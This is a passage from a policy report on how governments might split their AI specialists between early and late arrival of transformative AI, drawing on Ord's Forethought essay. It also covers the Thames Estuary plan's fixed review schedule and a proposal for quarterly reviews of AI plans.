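In his essay for Forethought, Ord recommends that governments prepare for both early and late arrival of transformative AI, giving the early case somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify because they would be least prepared for it. For example, if ministers accepted his estimate of a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives within five years, they might assign a third of their AI specialists to protections that could be ready by then. The others could work on legislation, research and training that would take longer to take effect.

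Ord also warns against putting all effort into the early case. Some work grows more valuable with time. Giving What We Can, a charity he helped found in 2009, had more than 10,000 members 17 years later. A policy that helps at first can also do harm later. American controls on chip exports may slow China for a few years, but Ord thinks that by 2035 they could have pushed it into building a stronger chip industry of its own.

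The main advantage of spreading effort over relying on a trigger is that nobody has to notice when a threshold is crossed. Somebody is already working on the law when the warning comes. But each team is smaller, and ministers would have to stop urgent work from drawing people away from the team whose danger seems furthest off.

### Scheduled reviews

A review on a fixed date can catch what a trigger misses, including a wrong estimate of lead time. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency checks the Thames plan's indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. It looks at population, housing, the condition of the walls, government policy and new climate projections, even if none has reached a threshold. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), a web page it keeps up to date, added a 15-year review in August 2026.

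Five years between reviews would be far too long for AI. The AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates substantially in April, August and November of 2026, and an annual review held in March would not have covered any of those changes until the following year. A government could review its AI plans every three months and hold an extra review whenever a model crossed an agreed threshold. The quarterly reviews would have to be short, because most of the specialists who write them also have to carry out the plans.
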